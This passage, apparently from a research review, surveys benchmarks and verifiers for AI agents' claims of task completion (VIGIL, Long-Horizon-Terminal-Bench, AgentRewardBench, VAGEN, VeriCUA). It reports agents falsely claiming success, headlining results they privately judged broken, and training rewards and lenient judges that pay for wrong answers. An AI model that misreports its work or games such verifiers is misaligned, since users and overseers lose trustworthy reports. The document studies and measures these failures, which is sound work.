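VIGIL's results also depend on its interface. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a model for robots, had a $W$ of 94.4% on the object-state questions but a $B$ of 0, because it answered only "success" or "fail" and never used the required labels. This failure to follow the format reveals little about whether the model could see that a door was open. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a report may bring out failures that a plain stop would not, and that they have not tested physical robots or other simulators. The prompt's wording seems to matter less. When they removed two warnings against claiming success too readily and reran 20 open-weight configurations, $B$ changed by at most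 4.8 points. They did not repeat this check with the closed models, including Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025).

### Partial credit in long terminal tasks

VIGIL's tasks are short, and $W$ gives no credit for partial work. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, tested 17 models on 46 much longer tasks, such as speeding up a database or repairing a pipeline that analyses satellite images. The agents worked through a command line with a limit of 90 minutes, and an average run took 239 turns. After each run, an executable checker gave each of $K$ subtasks a score $r_k$ between 0 and 1 and combined them with weights $w_k$:

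$$R = \frac{w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \cdots + w_K r_K}{w_1 + w_2 + \cdots + w_K}$$

If the three orders in the shop were equally weighted subtasks, an agent that cancelled only the lamp would score 2/3. An agent that did nothing would score 1/3, because the rug order was meant to stay open.

Li and colleagues counted a run as resolved when $R$ was at least 0.95. They sorted 660 unresolved runs by how they ended:

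| Ending | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Time ran out while the agent was working | 518 | 78% |
| The agent ended the run itself | 124 | 19% |
| The test software failed | 18 | 3% |

These shares are approximate because the paper's overall scores imply 732 unresolved runs, 72 of which it does not account for. The runs that timed out were mostly far from complete, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. On tasks of this length, agents failed by running out of time much more often than by stopping too soon.

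Of the 124 runs that agents ended themselves, 14 had a score of at least 0.75. Li and colleagues call these false finishes. In one, Kimi K2.7 Code stopped work on a database with a score of 0.92. Seven of the 14 were on a single legal task, where seven different models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left, so something about the task probably contributed. Across the benchmark, most of the credit depends on hidden tests with harder inputs than the visible ones, so an agent can pass every visible test without having finished the task. It could use the remaining time to write its own tests.

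This definition is narrower than the usual one, which sets no minimum score. The usual definition would also count any of the other 110 self-ended runs, all scoring below 0.75, in which the agent claimed success. Kimi K2.6's self-ended runs averaged only 0.11. Some of these agents may have admitted that they were giving up, but Li and colleagues did not classify the runs by what the agent claimed, so the true number of false finishes could be anywhere up to 124. It could be higher, because a run that stopped at 0.96 counts as resolved, and about half of the resolved runs fell short of a perfect score.

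The choice of cutoff can reverse an evaluator's impression of how agents fail. In VIGIL, most false claims came at zero progress and almost none came above 0.75. A cutoff of 0.75 would therefore exclude nearly all of them, although VIGIL's progress scale differs from Li and colleagues' score. To measure how often agents mislead their users, an evaluator needs to count false claims at every level of progress. Partial credit can then be used to separate near misses from claims made with no progress.

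### Training an agent to give an answer

A developer can train an agent to finish more often without making it much better at the task. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) introduces Parallel WebBench, a set of questions that require several facts from different pages of a website. WebExplorer-8B, an open web agent, received further training with GRPO and was tested on 150 new questions. Its completion rate, meaning the share of questions on which it gave a final answer in a readable format, correct or not, rose from 50.7% to 96.0% in the best of three training runs.

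The quality of the answers rose much less. F1, the paper's measure of quality, combines the share of the agent's items that are correct with the share of the correct items that it found. It rose from 0.25 to 0.45, and the share of fully correct answers rose from 22.0% to 33.3%. Subtracting the fully correct answers from all the answers given shows that wrong or incomplete final answers rose from about 29% of questions to about 63%. Some of these contained entries such as "not found", which at least show the user that something is missing, but without such entries a user may not notice that a list lacks most of its items.

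The training reward helps to explain this. It was

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{process}}$$

where the second term rewards a well-formed answer and the third rewards productive use of the search tools. Each term is at most 1, so a completely wrong answer could earn 0.8 out of a possible 1.8. One agent got exactly that after six rounds of searching, and the paper notes that it would have scored worse by giving no answer. In the terms of the earlier calculation, a claim of success paid well even when the agent had no chance of being right.

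The correctness term was also lenient. Two of the trained agents were asked for the Angry Birds animated series released from 2022 to 2024, and both stopped after finding two of the seven titles. The scoring program gave partial credit for text that resembled the right answer, and both agents got 0.78 for correctness and 1.58 overall. Finding the other five titles could have added at most 0.22, which is a weak incentive to keep searching.

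The paper attributes the agents' early stops to this reward, but all three training runs used the same weights, so the explanation is untested. It counts a stop as premature if, among other conditions, the agent answers before using half of its rounds and finds less than 60% of the items. Among questions not answered perfectly, the share of premature stops rose from 14% for the original agent to 39% for the agent with the highest completion rate. Part of that rise is because the original agent often gave no answer.

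The step budget further complicates the comparison. Agents had 8 rounds to answer during training but 16 in the main test. The trained agents typically used 7 or 8, so they may have learned to finish within the training limit, which looks premature when the limit doubles. When the test also allowed 8 rounds, the premature share for the same agent was only 10%, partly because a stop then had to come within the first few rounds to count as premature.

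The grading seems sound enough for these comparisons. GPT-4.1-mini judged the final answers against reference answers, and people checked 50 of its verdicts. The model passed one of the 43 answers that people considered wrong and failed one of the seven that they considered right. Seven correct answers are too few for a useful estimate of how often it fails correct answers.

### Admitting a flaw and claiming success anyway

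In a long report, an agent can admit failure in one place and claim success in another. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agent systems on 100 research tasks drawn from published papers. A judging agent inspected the code, data, logs and final report of each of the 800 runs. In 82.5% of them, it found that the agent had identified a severe flaw in its own work and submitted the report without fixing it.

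In one run, an agent compared a simple model for forecasting a building's energy use with a neural network and found that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. In its own review, the agent noted that the neural network was almost certainly broken and called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but it still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure. A verifier would find a claim of success if it read only the abstract, and something close to an honest stop if it read only the review. For such reports, a verifier has to check whether the main claim reflects the problems the agent found.

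An agent can also stop too early within one stage and still finish the run. In a task on the climate impact of argan oil, an agent searched for the energy needed to extract the oil. It stopped after one search showed that the figure was not readily available, and used figures for rapeseed and coconut instead. It disclosed the substitution in its report, but the answer depended on the missing data. A record of how the run ended would show an ordinary finish.

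Fei and colleagues use a separate label, premature termination, for agents that give up at the first difficulty in running an experiment. This category and two others for failing to change a plan together make up only about 3% of all the failures they recorded. All the agents had fixed limits on time and tokens, so some may have stopped early to save time for the report. The paper does not compare early stops with the remaining budget.

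The judge's labels agreed fairly well with human experts' labels on 50 runs (Cohen's kappa was 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Fei and colleagues don't report agreement for individual labels, and they are less confident in the group that includes both premature termination and unfixed flaws. The 82.5% figure is therefore evidence that the problem is common, but not a precise estimate of its rate.

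## How reward models judge a claim of success

VIGIL could label false reports because its scoring rule had access to the simulator's hidden state. A reward model that scores runs on live websites or desktop software usually lacks that access. It uses a record of the run to judge whether the task is complete, and that record often includes the agent's own claim of success.

### What the judge reads

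A long run produces more screenshots than a model can read carefully in one pass, so most designs leave something out. WebVoyager's judge receives up to the last 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer, but no list of actions. WebJudge, a later design, receives the full list of actions and a selection of relevant screenshots, but not the final answer, because the agent may have invented it. Rosset and colleagues compared the two and built a third judge, the Universal Verifier, which reads both the actions and the final answer and picks screenshots separately for each requirement of the task.

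*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simpler judge. Its input is the agent's reasoning and actions, plus the final state of the page as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's elements).

The choice of screenshots affects how well a judge can check a claim of success. Suppose the shop agent cancels the lamp order at step 6 and the kettle order at step 13. The last screen may show that the kettle was cancelled but nothing about the lamp. A judge that sees only that screen has to either accept the agent's claim about the lamp without evidence or fail a correct run.

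Xiong and colleagues measured the effect with a judging method called ZeroGUI, averaged over eight models. When the judge was given the last ten screenshots instead of the last two, its recall, the share of successful runs that it passed, rose from 70.7% to 84.9%. Its precision, the share of passed runs that had succeeded, stayed at 84.9%. The published figures imply that its false acceptance rate, the share of failed runs that it passed, rose slightly, from about 13% to 15%.

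The Universal Verifier scores every screenshot for its relevance to each requirement and keeps the top few for each one. It therefore keeps the page that confirms the lamp's cancellation, even though the agent saw that page long before the end of the run.

### How the judge decides what counts as success

An instruction such as "cancel the lamp and the kettle and leave the rug alone" implies several checks. Some judges get a general prompt and work out the checks as they go. Others first write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each.

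Rosset and colleagues found that rubrics written by a model often contained requirements that the user had never stated. One task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket prices, a link to the event and links to Spotify, and the run failed with 5 out of 9. The run scored 5 out of 6 and passed under an improved rubric without those extras. When a single call to the model both wrote and applied the rubric, the model wrote criteria that fitted what the agent had done. The Universal Verifier avoids this by writing the rubric from the task alone, before it reads the run.

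Xiong and colleagues' method, AdaptRubric, sorts each instruction into one of eight families, such as answering a question, editing an item or deleting one. Each family has a fixed set of checks. Under the deletion checks, the judge should not pass a run that deleted one item when the user asked to delete all of them, or a run whose last screen still shows a confirmation dialog. The false finish in the shop is almost exactly the second case. A model may then add up to two reminders based on the instruction, such as to check that the rug order is still open.

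With one judge model, accuracy was 81.5% without any written criteria, about 85% with either the family checks or the reminders, and 86.9% with both.

### From evidence to a verdict

The simplest judges write out some reasoning and then answer yes or no. NNetNav, one of the older methods that Lù and colleagues tested, gives a rating from 1 to 5 and counts 4 or more as success.

The Universal Verifier scores each criterion twice, first from the written record of actions alone and then with the screenshots. A large difference between the two scores suggests that the agent claimed something it never saw or did, and the screenshots take precedence. The verifier next checks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in the shopping basket, and finally decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. A typical run with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls, whereas AdaptRubric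 needed about three per run, a difference that matters to a trainer who has to score many thousands of runs.

The wording of the prompt can change which errors a judge makes without making it much more accurate. *CUARewardBench* tested seven models on 272 desktop runs that people had labelled, 139 of them successful. When the prompt asked only whether the run had succeeded, the best single model, GLM-4.5V, passed 29% of the failed runs and failed 7% of the successful ones. When a second prompt also asked it to look for redundant steps, the first error and better actions, it passed 17% of the failed runs but failed 23% of the successful ones. Overall accuracy was 82% with the first prompt and 80% with the second.

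A developer can reduce both kinds of error by letting the judge abstain. *CUARewardBench* combined three judges, made from two models and two prompts, and accepted a verdict only when all three agreed. They agreed on 178 of the 272 runs and were wrong on 15 of those. The other 94 runs, about a third, got no verdict. A developer could mask these runs in training, but they may be the unclear cases an agent could learn most from. *CUARewardBench* did not test the method in training.

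### Typical errors at the finish

A judge that reads the agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistake. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that had to filter a list by an ID number. After several failed attempts, it wrote that it had succeeded, although no filter was active. The judge, GPT-4o, repeated this claim in its own reasoning and marked the run as successful. In another case, the agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second product in the first row and described it as the right one, and the judge made the same mistake.

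One of Lù and colleagues' experiments gives an idea of how much the written account contributes. They varied what a small judge model, GPT-4o mini, could see of the final page:

| Final page shown to the judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot and accessibility tree | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| Accessibility tree only | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Screenshot only | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% |

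When the judge couldn't see the page, its precision was less than 4 points below its best value. It could apparently reach most of its verdicts from the agent's reasoning and actions, and it made little use of evidence that might have contradicted them. But the experiment kept the agent's words, so it doesn't measure how much they misled the judge.

Rosset and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between WebVoyager's judge, which reads the agent's final answer, and WebJudge, which does not. On 140 runs labelled by in-house experts, WebJudge in its original form passed 22% of the failed runs and WebVoyager's judge passed 45%, but the two used different models. When both used GPT-5.2, the rates were 7% and 10%, while WebJudge rejected 57% of the successful runs and WebVoyager's judge rejected 44%. Leaving out the final answer therefore seems to give less protection against passing failed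 runs than the original figures suggest, and it may make correct runs harder to recognise. The judges also differ in their prompts and choice of screenshots, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the final answer.

Screenshots sometimes don't show the fact that decides whether the agent succeeded. In one *CUARewardBench* task, the agent compressed an image to under 600 kilobytes, as asked, but no screenshot showed the file size. Only one of GLM-4.5V's 53 wrong verdicts, however, came from evidence that the screenshots could not contain. Faulty reasoning caused 19 and misread images 16, and the rest came from misunderstood actions or a lack of knowledge about the software. These were desktop runs of fewer than 25 steps, and hidden conditions may matter more on websites, where the state is in a remote database. A verifier that acts in the environment can look up such facts, but the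 judge could have avoided most of these 53 errors by reading the available evidence better.

Judges also accept partial work, especially when the visible part looks right. An agent told to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box put it in the basket and stopped, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. Another agent crossed out a line of text but missed the last few characters. In a case from Xiong and colleagues, the user wanted a greeting at the top of a note, but the agent typed it below the existing sentence. Two judging methods passed the run because the greeting was there. The family checks and the specific reminders corrected the error only when used together.

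A reward model can also fail a correct run. GLM-4.5V correctly identified that an agent had set a comma as the decimal separator, but after further reasoning it marked the run as a failure. A rubric with invented requirements can also fail a correct run when the agent takes an unexpected route. Rosset and colleagues therefore instruct their verifier to focus on the user's main aim. For example, someone who wants a table at a restaurant will usually accept a booking through a different website from the one they named.

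An agent can do good work and still choose the wrong finish action. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that had the travel time between two places in Pittsburgh on its screen but reported the task as infeasible. The judge's assessment mentioned that the answer was on the screen but missed the false report. This is a false admission of failure, the reverse of a false finish. To catch either one, a judge has to compare the agent's report with the evidence.

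### What AgentRewardBench measured

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by four agents on 351 tasks from five web benchmarks. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL, so the absolute scores describe older systems. Six experts labelled each run for success, for unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and for repetition. On a subset of runs labelled twice, the experts agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

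The most precise of the 12 judges, GPT-4o with the accessibility tree, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. NNetNav had the lowest precision, at 52.5%. If a developer had used the most precise judge to select successful runs for training, about three in ten of the selected runs would have been failures. The GPT-4o mini judge was far worse at detecting side effects, and more than nine in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

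The benchmarks' own rule-based checks made the opposite error, failing 44% of the runs that experts considered successful (55.9% recall), though their precision was higher, at 83.8%. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and the rule rejected the answer because it accepted only the park's name. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, the Claude agent's success rate was 55.1% according to experts, 30.8% according to the rules and 64.1% according to a GPT-4o judge.

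The rules undercounted successes more for some agents than for others, enough to change their rankings. On WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL scored 29.5% and GPT-4o 25.6% under the rules, but experts' judgments gave GPT-4o 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. Training on these rules would leave many correct finishes unrewarded and give agents an incentive to learn the expected wording.

Even the expert labels can be disputed. Rosset and colleagues had an expert recheck 30 runs that the agents had chosen to end and the benchmark had labelled successful. Under a stricter standard, the expert judged eight of them failures. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose an item with a phone screenshot. The sample is small and only one person judged it, but it suggests that judges and labels disagree partly over how strictly to read an instruction.

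### Why precision depends on the agent

When most of an agent's finishes are wrong, many of the finishes a judge accepts can be false even if its error rates are modest. Suppose that 30% of finishes are correct and that the judge has a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 20%. Out of 100 finishes, the judge accepts 24 of the 30 correct ones and 7 of the 70 incorrect ones, so 7 of the 31 it accepts, or about 23%, are false.

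In the notation of the earlier calculation, with $p$ now the share of all finishes that are correct, the false share of accepted finishes is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p(1-m)+(1-p)f}$$

If only 10 of 100 finishes are correct, the same judge accepts 8 correct finishes and 9 false ones, so more than half of the finishes it accepts are false. If 60 are correct, only 8% of the finishes it accepts are false. Rewards for claiming success are therefore least reliable for a weak agent early in training, or for any agent on very hard tasks.

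Precision figures from different test sets are hard to compare for the same reason. About 27% of the runs in AgentRewardBench succeeded, compared with 51% in CUARewardBench. GLM-4.5V with the stricter prompt had a precision of 82.9% on CUARewardBench, while the best judge in AgentRewardBench had 69.8%. If GLM-4.5V had the same error rates on a set where 27% of runs succeed, its precision would be about 64%.

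Error rates are a better basis for comparison, though the tasks and labelling standards still differ:

| Source and judge | Successful runs in the set | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues: GPT-4o judge | 27% | about 13% | 17% |
| Lù and colleagues: benchmark rules | 27% | about 4% | 44% |
| *CUARewardBench*: GLM-4.5V, stricter prompt | 51% | 17% | 23% |
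| Rosset and colleagues: WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o, in-house set | 58% | 45% | 24% |
| Rosset and colleagues: Universal Verifier, in-house set | 58% | 1% | 32% |
| Rosset and colleagues: Universal Verifier, external set | 16% | 8% | 31% |
| Xiong and colleagues: AdaptRubric, mean of eight models | 50% | 13% | 14% |

The false acceptance rates for Lù and colleagues and for Xiong and colleagues are estimates based on the published precision, recall and share of successful runs.

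The first row probably understates how often a judge passes failed runs that agents ended themselves. Rosset and colleagues counted only 595 such endings in AgentRewardBench, 283 of them failures. The remaining runs exceeded their step budgets, and many of them may be easy for a judge to reject. If all of the GPT-4o judge's wrong acceptances were among those 283 failures, it would have passed about 45% of them. The true figure could be anywhere below that.

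The two rows for the Universal Verifier show how the base rate of success affects the share of accepted runs that are failures. Almost every run it accepted in the in-house set was a real success, while roughly four in ten were failures in the external set. Its false acceptance rate was higher in the external set, but the larger cause was that successes were scarce there. With the external set's error rates and the in-house mix of runs, only about 8% of accepted runs would have been failures.

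### How well the newer judges agree with people

Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. On the external set of 106 runs, labelled by annotators from the company Browserbase, Cohen's kappa for the outcome was 0.58 between the verifier and the human labels, and 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators.

However, the annotators gave those labels after reading the verifier's verdict and reasoning. Against the labels they gave beforehand, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators, and it marked 62% of the runs that people had considered successful as failures. Annotators changed 34 outcome labels after reading its reasoning, 31 of them from success to failure.

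Some of those changes look like real corrections. For example, one annotator had passed a run in which the agent found the right page of neighbourhood maps and extracted their names, but never gave the list to the user. But a detailed written argument can also persuade people who were right the first time, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The in-house set, where kappa was 0.64, is better evidence for the verifier, although the verifier's designers tuned it on that set.

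Switching WebVoyager's judge from GPT-4o to the stronger GPT-5.2 made it accept far fewer failed runs but reject many more successful ones. The Universal Verifier, also using GPT-5.2, made fewer errors of both kinds. It still rejected about a third of successful runs, which weakens the reward for finishing a task correctly.

Xiong and colleagues report more balanced errors on 1,409 runs from computers, phones and websites. Their method, AdaptRubric, averaged 86.7% accuracy across eight judge models, against 85.0% for ZeroGUI and 82.7% for OS-Themis, a judge that checks milestones. The best combination, AdaptRubric with Gemini 3 Flash, reached 90.8%. They developed the rubrics partly on runs from AndroidWorld, which also supplies the test's phone tasks, so AdaptRubric's accuracy on those tasks may be somewhat inflated. AdaptRubric also had the highest average accuracy on the Ubuntu, Windows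 and web tasks.

### Scoring an agent that the website blocked

Rosset and colleagues score the result separately from the agent's work, so an agent that meets a login wall and reports it loses credit only for the result. A single score would either penalise the agent for correct work or credit the agent as though the user had got what they wanted.

The outcome reward is 1 or 0, depending on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process reward is the share of available points that the agent earned:

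$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \text{points earned}_i}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \text{points available}_i}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ contains only the criteria that apply. If the user wants the price of a window seat on a direct flight and no direct flight exists, the seat-price criterion drops out of both sums.

In the shop, a rubric might give 4 points for the lamp, 4 for the kettle and 2 for leaving the rug alone. The agent that met repeated server errors on the kettle's page and reported them could earn all 10 process points but an outcome score of 0. The agent that left the cancellation form unconfirmed and claimed success would lose the kettle's 4 points, for a process score of 0.6 and an outcome score of 0. The process score separates the honest stop from the false finish, but a blocked agent gets full process credit only if it clearly reports the obstacle.

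Under the same rules, an agent that stops just before a step such as payment succeeds on both scores if the user has not given permission for that step, and fails on both if the user has.

The process and outcome scores often differ. On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, the Universal Verifier gave GPT-5 a success rate of 63.5% for process and 39.9% for outcome. Blocked agents may not account for the whole gap, because a process score of 0.8 or more counts as success even if the agent made some mistakes.

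People find process harder to judge than outcome. On the external set, before the annotators saw the verifier's verdicts, their agreement (kappa) was 0.57 on outcome and 0.36 to 0.45 on process. Rewarding process alone would therefore mean training on the noisier signal. It would also give the agent less reason to look for a way around an obstacle, since a well-reported failure would score as high as a success.

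### Judging a patch without running it

A coding agent usually finishes by submitting a patch, a set of changes to a program's files. Unit tests can check the patch, but someone has to write them and build an environment to run them in. An execution-free verifier instead predicts whether the patch works without running the code. It reads the bug description and the patch, and often the agent's trajectory. Its score is typically a probability, so it can score two patches differently even when both fail the tests. But it can also pass a patch that looks right and fails on an input, because some failures only show up when the code runs.

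*SWE-RM*, an ICLR 2026 paper, found that two verifiers can be almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts and still produce very different results when their scores are used as rewards in reinforcement learning. Training also depends on classification accuracy, which is how well the scores separate working patches from failing ones, and calibration, which means that patches scored at 0.8 work about 80% of the time.

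A verifier can rank patches correctly and still give a poor training signal. Suppose an agent makes two attempts at each of two bugs. On the first bug, the verifier gives a working patch 0.9 and a broken one 0.8. On the second, it gives two broken patches 0.7 and 0.1. A developer who picks the higher score each time gets the best available patch for both bugs. But under the leave-one-out rule, the working patch has an advantage of only 0.1, while the higher-scored broken patch on the second bug has an advantage of 0.6. Training would therefore push the agent six times as strongly towards that broken patch as towards the working one. If the 0.7 was due to a confident closing message, training would reinforce that message.

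The evidence from agents that operate a screen is weaker. Xiong and colleagues trained the same phone agent with four different judging methods and tested it on 117 phone tasks from the MobileWorld benchmark. AdaptRubric gave the highest success rate, 23.9%, but the other three gave 22.2% to 23.1%, a difference of only one or two tasks. All four did better than the untrained agent's 19.7%, a figure taken from another paper. Xiong and colleagues reported only task success, so their results don't show whether a more accurate judge made the agent's claims of success more honest.

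## Checking the finish signal against the environment

Screenshots show only the parts of the state that the agent visited. When the shop agent reports both orders as cancelled, a verifier can check directly by querying the database or opening the kettle's order page. If the check fails, the developer can have the system either end the run without a reward or tell the agent that the task is unfinished and let it continue.

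### Programs that read the final state

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, built executable checkers for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. For each application, a coding agent wrote a set of small programs that read its state through a reliable route, such as a browser's debugging interface, the application's database or a saved file. Each task has about seven checks on average, and the reward is the share that pass:

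$$R = \frac{N_{\text{pass}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

One task asks for three nested collections in Zotero, a reference manager. Wei and colleagues list five checks for it: three test whether the collections exist, and two test whether they are nested. An agent that creates all three without nesting them earns 3/5, whether or not it admits that the nesting is missing. GPT-5.4 completed 68.3% of the tasks with an average reward of 88.4%, which implies that its incomplete runs earned an average of about 63%.

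The checkers matched the human verdict on 113 of 120 runs. A judge that used the same checklist but read the agent's record and screenshots matched it on 95. The judge missed errors that look small on screen. In one spreadsheet, an agent typed "alpha beta" into a single cell when the task called for two adjacent cells. A program that reads the cells detects this immediately.

Most of the work comes before the run, in writing the checkers and finding their bugs. An agent using the photo program darktable correctly tagged three photos, but the checker looked for the tag in the wrong database file and marked four of the ten criteria as failed. To find such bugs, Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the checkers' verdicts with those of a language model. The verdicts differed on 159 tasks. The checker was at fault in 76 of these, and an automated repair process fixed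 68.

The repairs raised the checkers' agreement with people on the 120 labelled runs from 85.2% to 94.1%. Before the repairs, the checkers were only about six points better than the judge. The method can't find a bug when the language model makes the same mistake as the checker.

### A verifier that operates the application

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VAGEN, a verifier agent that needs no code written for the task. VAGEN receives the instruction, the last screenshot and a summary of what the agent being checked did. A separate model writes the summary and leaves out that agent's plans, which may contain mistakes. But the summary keeps the agent's descriptions of the screen, so if the agent misread the screen, the error can still reach VAGEN.

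VAGEN first checks the last screenshot and the summary, which take the least work to examine, and gives a verdict if they are enough. If not, it looks at earlier screenshots, and if those are also insufficient, it runs commands or clicks through the application. In the shop, the last screenshot might confirm that the kettle order is cancelled, and an earlier one might confirm the same for the lamp. If the agent never opened the rug's page, VAGEN would have to open it.

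Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN on 361 desktop runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it agreed with human labels on 92.9% of them, compared with 84.7% for the best read-only judge built on the same model. The published figures imply that VAGEN passed about 11% of the failed runs and the read-only judge about 24%. VAGEN's advantage came largely from checking the environment instead of only reading the record of the run. When Cui and colleagues removed its tools for acting in the environment, its agreement with the benchmark's own scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5%, about the level of a read-only judge.

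VAGEN took time to use that access, averaging 17 steps per run, compared with 28 for the agent it was checking. VAGEN generated about 50% more text than ZeroGUI, a read-only judge, but viewed slightly fewer screenshots.

The human labels also exposed errors in the benchmark's scripts. The scripts never marked a failed run as successful, but two annotators agreed that the scripts had rejected 34 successful runs, about one success in seven. In one task, the agent changed Chrome's language to Korean as instructed, but it used a shell command instead of the settings page, and the script marked the run as a failure. Another script rejected the file name "Mount Huashan.jpg" because its list of accepted names, which included "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg", didn't contain it. An agent trained with rewards from these scripts would get no reward for some correct finishes.

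### A judge that learns when to look

A verifier must also decide when to stop, since it can give a verdict now or gather more evidence first. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to make this choice. The judge reads the instruction, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots, then writes three to five criteria and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. It passes the run if every criterion is satisfied and fails it if any is violated.

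If no criteria are violated but some are unresolved, the judge can send the unresolved ones to a second model, the probe. The probe operates the application and returns updated marks with screenshots as evidence. The judge can use the probe at most twice per run, for up to 15 steps each time. Only the judge is trained, so any improvement comes from changes in what it sends to the probe and when it stops.

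During training, an executable checker records whether the task is complete before the probe touches anything. The judge's reward depends on whether its final verdict matches that result and whether it used the probe:

| Final verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Incorrect | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or unreadable | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Let $a_0$ be the chance that an immediate verdict is correct, and $a_1$ the chance that a verdict after probing is correct. If the judge always reaches a verdict, its expected reward is $1.7a_0 - 0.7$ without the probe and $a_1 - 0.3$ with it. Probing therefore pays when

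$$a_0 < \frac{a_1 + 0.4}{1.7}$$

If the probe is certain to settle the question, the judge should probe whenever its confidence in its verdict is below about 82%. If probing leads to a correct verdict 90% of the time, the threshold is about 76%. The reward therefore favours a probe not only when the verdict from screenshots is likely to be wrong, as Wang and colleagues describe, but also when it is probably right but far from certain. This is sensible for a verifier whose mistakes become another agent's training signal.

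The reward can also encourage useless probing. It penalizes a wrong verdict less after a probe, so a judge that is less than 57% sure gains by probing even if the probe reveals nothing. It also penalizes an unresolved verdict more than a wrong one, so the judge does best to guess after its last probe, much as an agent under a 0/1 reward does best to claim success. A developer who wanted to mask doubtful runs would need a judge that could return an unresolved verdict without this penalty.

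The trained judge, which has 4 billion parameters, agreed with the scripts on 82.0% of runs from OSWorld, a desktop benchmark. ZeroGUI, using the same underlying model, agreed on 71.5%, and GPT-5.4, prompted to judge with the same probe, agreed on 81.9%. The trained judge did much better than GPT-5.4 on phone tasks (77.5% against 64.0%). Both were weak on web tasks (62.8% and 58.5%).

When GPT-5.4 also received worked examples, the trained judge still used 48% to 60% fewer probe tokens, depending on the benchmark. This count omits the tokens that the judges themselves used.

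Most of the improvement from training on OSWorld came before reinforcement learning. Imitating about 1,270 verdict records from a stronger model raised agreement from 73.7% to 79.4%, and reinforcement learning with the reward in the table then added 2.6 points.

Access to the environment helps only if the verifier checks the right place. Wang and colleagues also ran VAGEN with the 4-billion-parameter model, and its average agreement across the three benchmarks was 64%, slightly below ZeroGUI's 65%. In one example, the agent had to disable the Presenter Console in a presentation program. The trained judge named the menu containing the setting, and the probe found it in two steps. When another judge named only the condition to check, the probe searched for nine steps without finding the setting.

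What the verifier looks for first also matters. If every slide must have notes, one slide without them proves failure, but proving success requires checking every slide. On such a task, GPT-5.4 requested a comparison of all the slides and reached no verdict, while the trained judge requested a search for a slide with missing notes and stopped when the probe found one.

### Checks that change what they inspect

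A verifier can accidentally complete a task that the agent falsely reported as finished. If the shop agent didn't confirm the kettle's cancellation form and a verifier clicked the confirm button to see what happened, the verifier would cancel the order itself and then find the task complete.

OpenComputer has a milder version of this problem. After a run ends, its software tries to save the open file in applications where saving matters, then runs the checks. Some tasks explicitly tell the agent to save the file, but an agent that forgets can still get full credit for work that would have been lost when the application closed.

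When Cui and colleagues ran VAGEN several times on the same final state and took a majority vote, they tried to prevent such changes by instructing it not to alter key evidence and using a second model to help enforce the rule. Accuracy was only slightly lower without the restriction, so harmful changes seem to have been uncommon in these tests. But an instruction doesn't make changes technically impossible, and they recommend running verifiers in an isolated environment with limited permissions.

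Probing also changes how a developer can train the verifier. Group-based training needs several attempts from the same starting point, but VeriCUA's judge starts from the state that another agent left behind. Replaying that agent's actions may not recreate the state, and the first probe may alter it. Wang and colleagues therefore allow one attempt per final state and compare its reward with those for other runs in the same batch:

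$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the batch. Unlike comparing verdicts on the same run, this gives a correct verdict on an easy case as much credit as an equally rewarded verdict on a hard one.

For the accuracy tests, Wang and colleagues replayed the runs and kept only those that gave the same result six times. The agreement figures therefore exclude the states that were hardest to reproduce.

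### Ending the run when the check fails

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can't try again after a failed check. Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent this way on 6,000 synthetic desktop tasks, with a reward of 1 if VAGEN passed the run and 0 otherwise. The agent's success rate on a separate benchmark rose from 22.4% to 34.3%. With rewards from ProRe, an earlier verifier that also probes the environment, the rate reached 30.5%.

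Wang and colleagues found a smaller effect. The share of 280 tasks that an agent solved at least once in four attempts rose from 43.9% to 47.1% with rewards from the trained judge and to 45.4% with rewards from ZeroGUI, a difference of five tasks between the two. Probing can explain little of this, since the judge tried to use the probe in only 4.3% of cases during the agent's training and based nearly all its verdicts on the recorded actions and screenshots.

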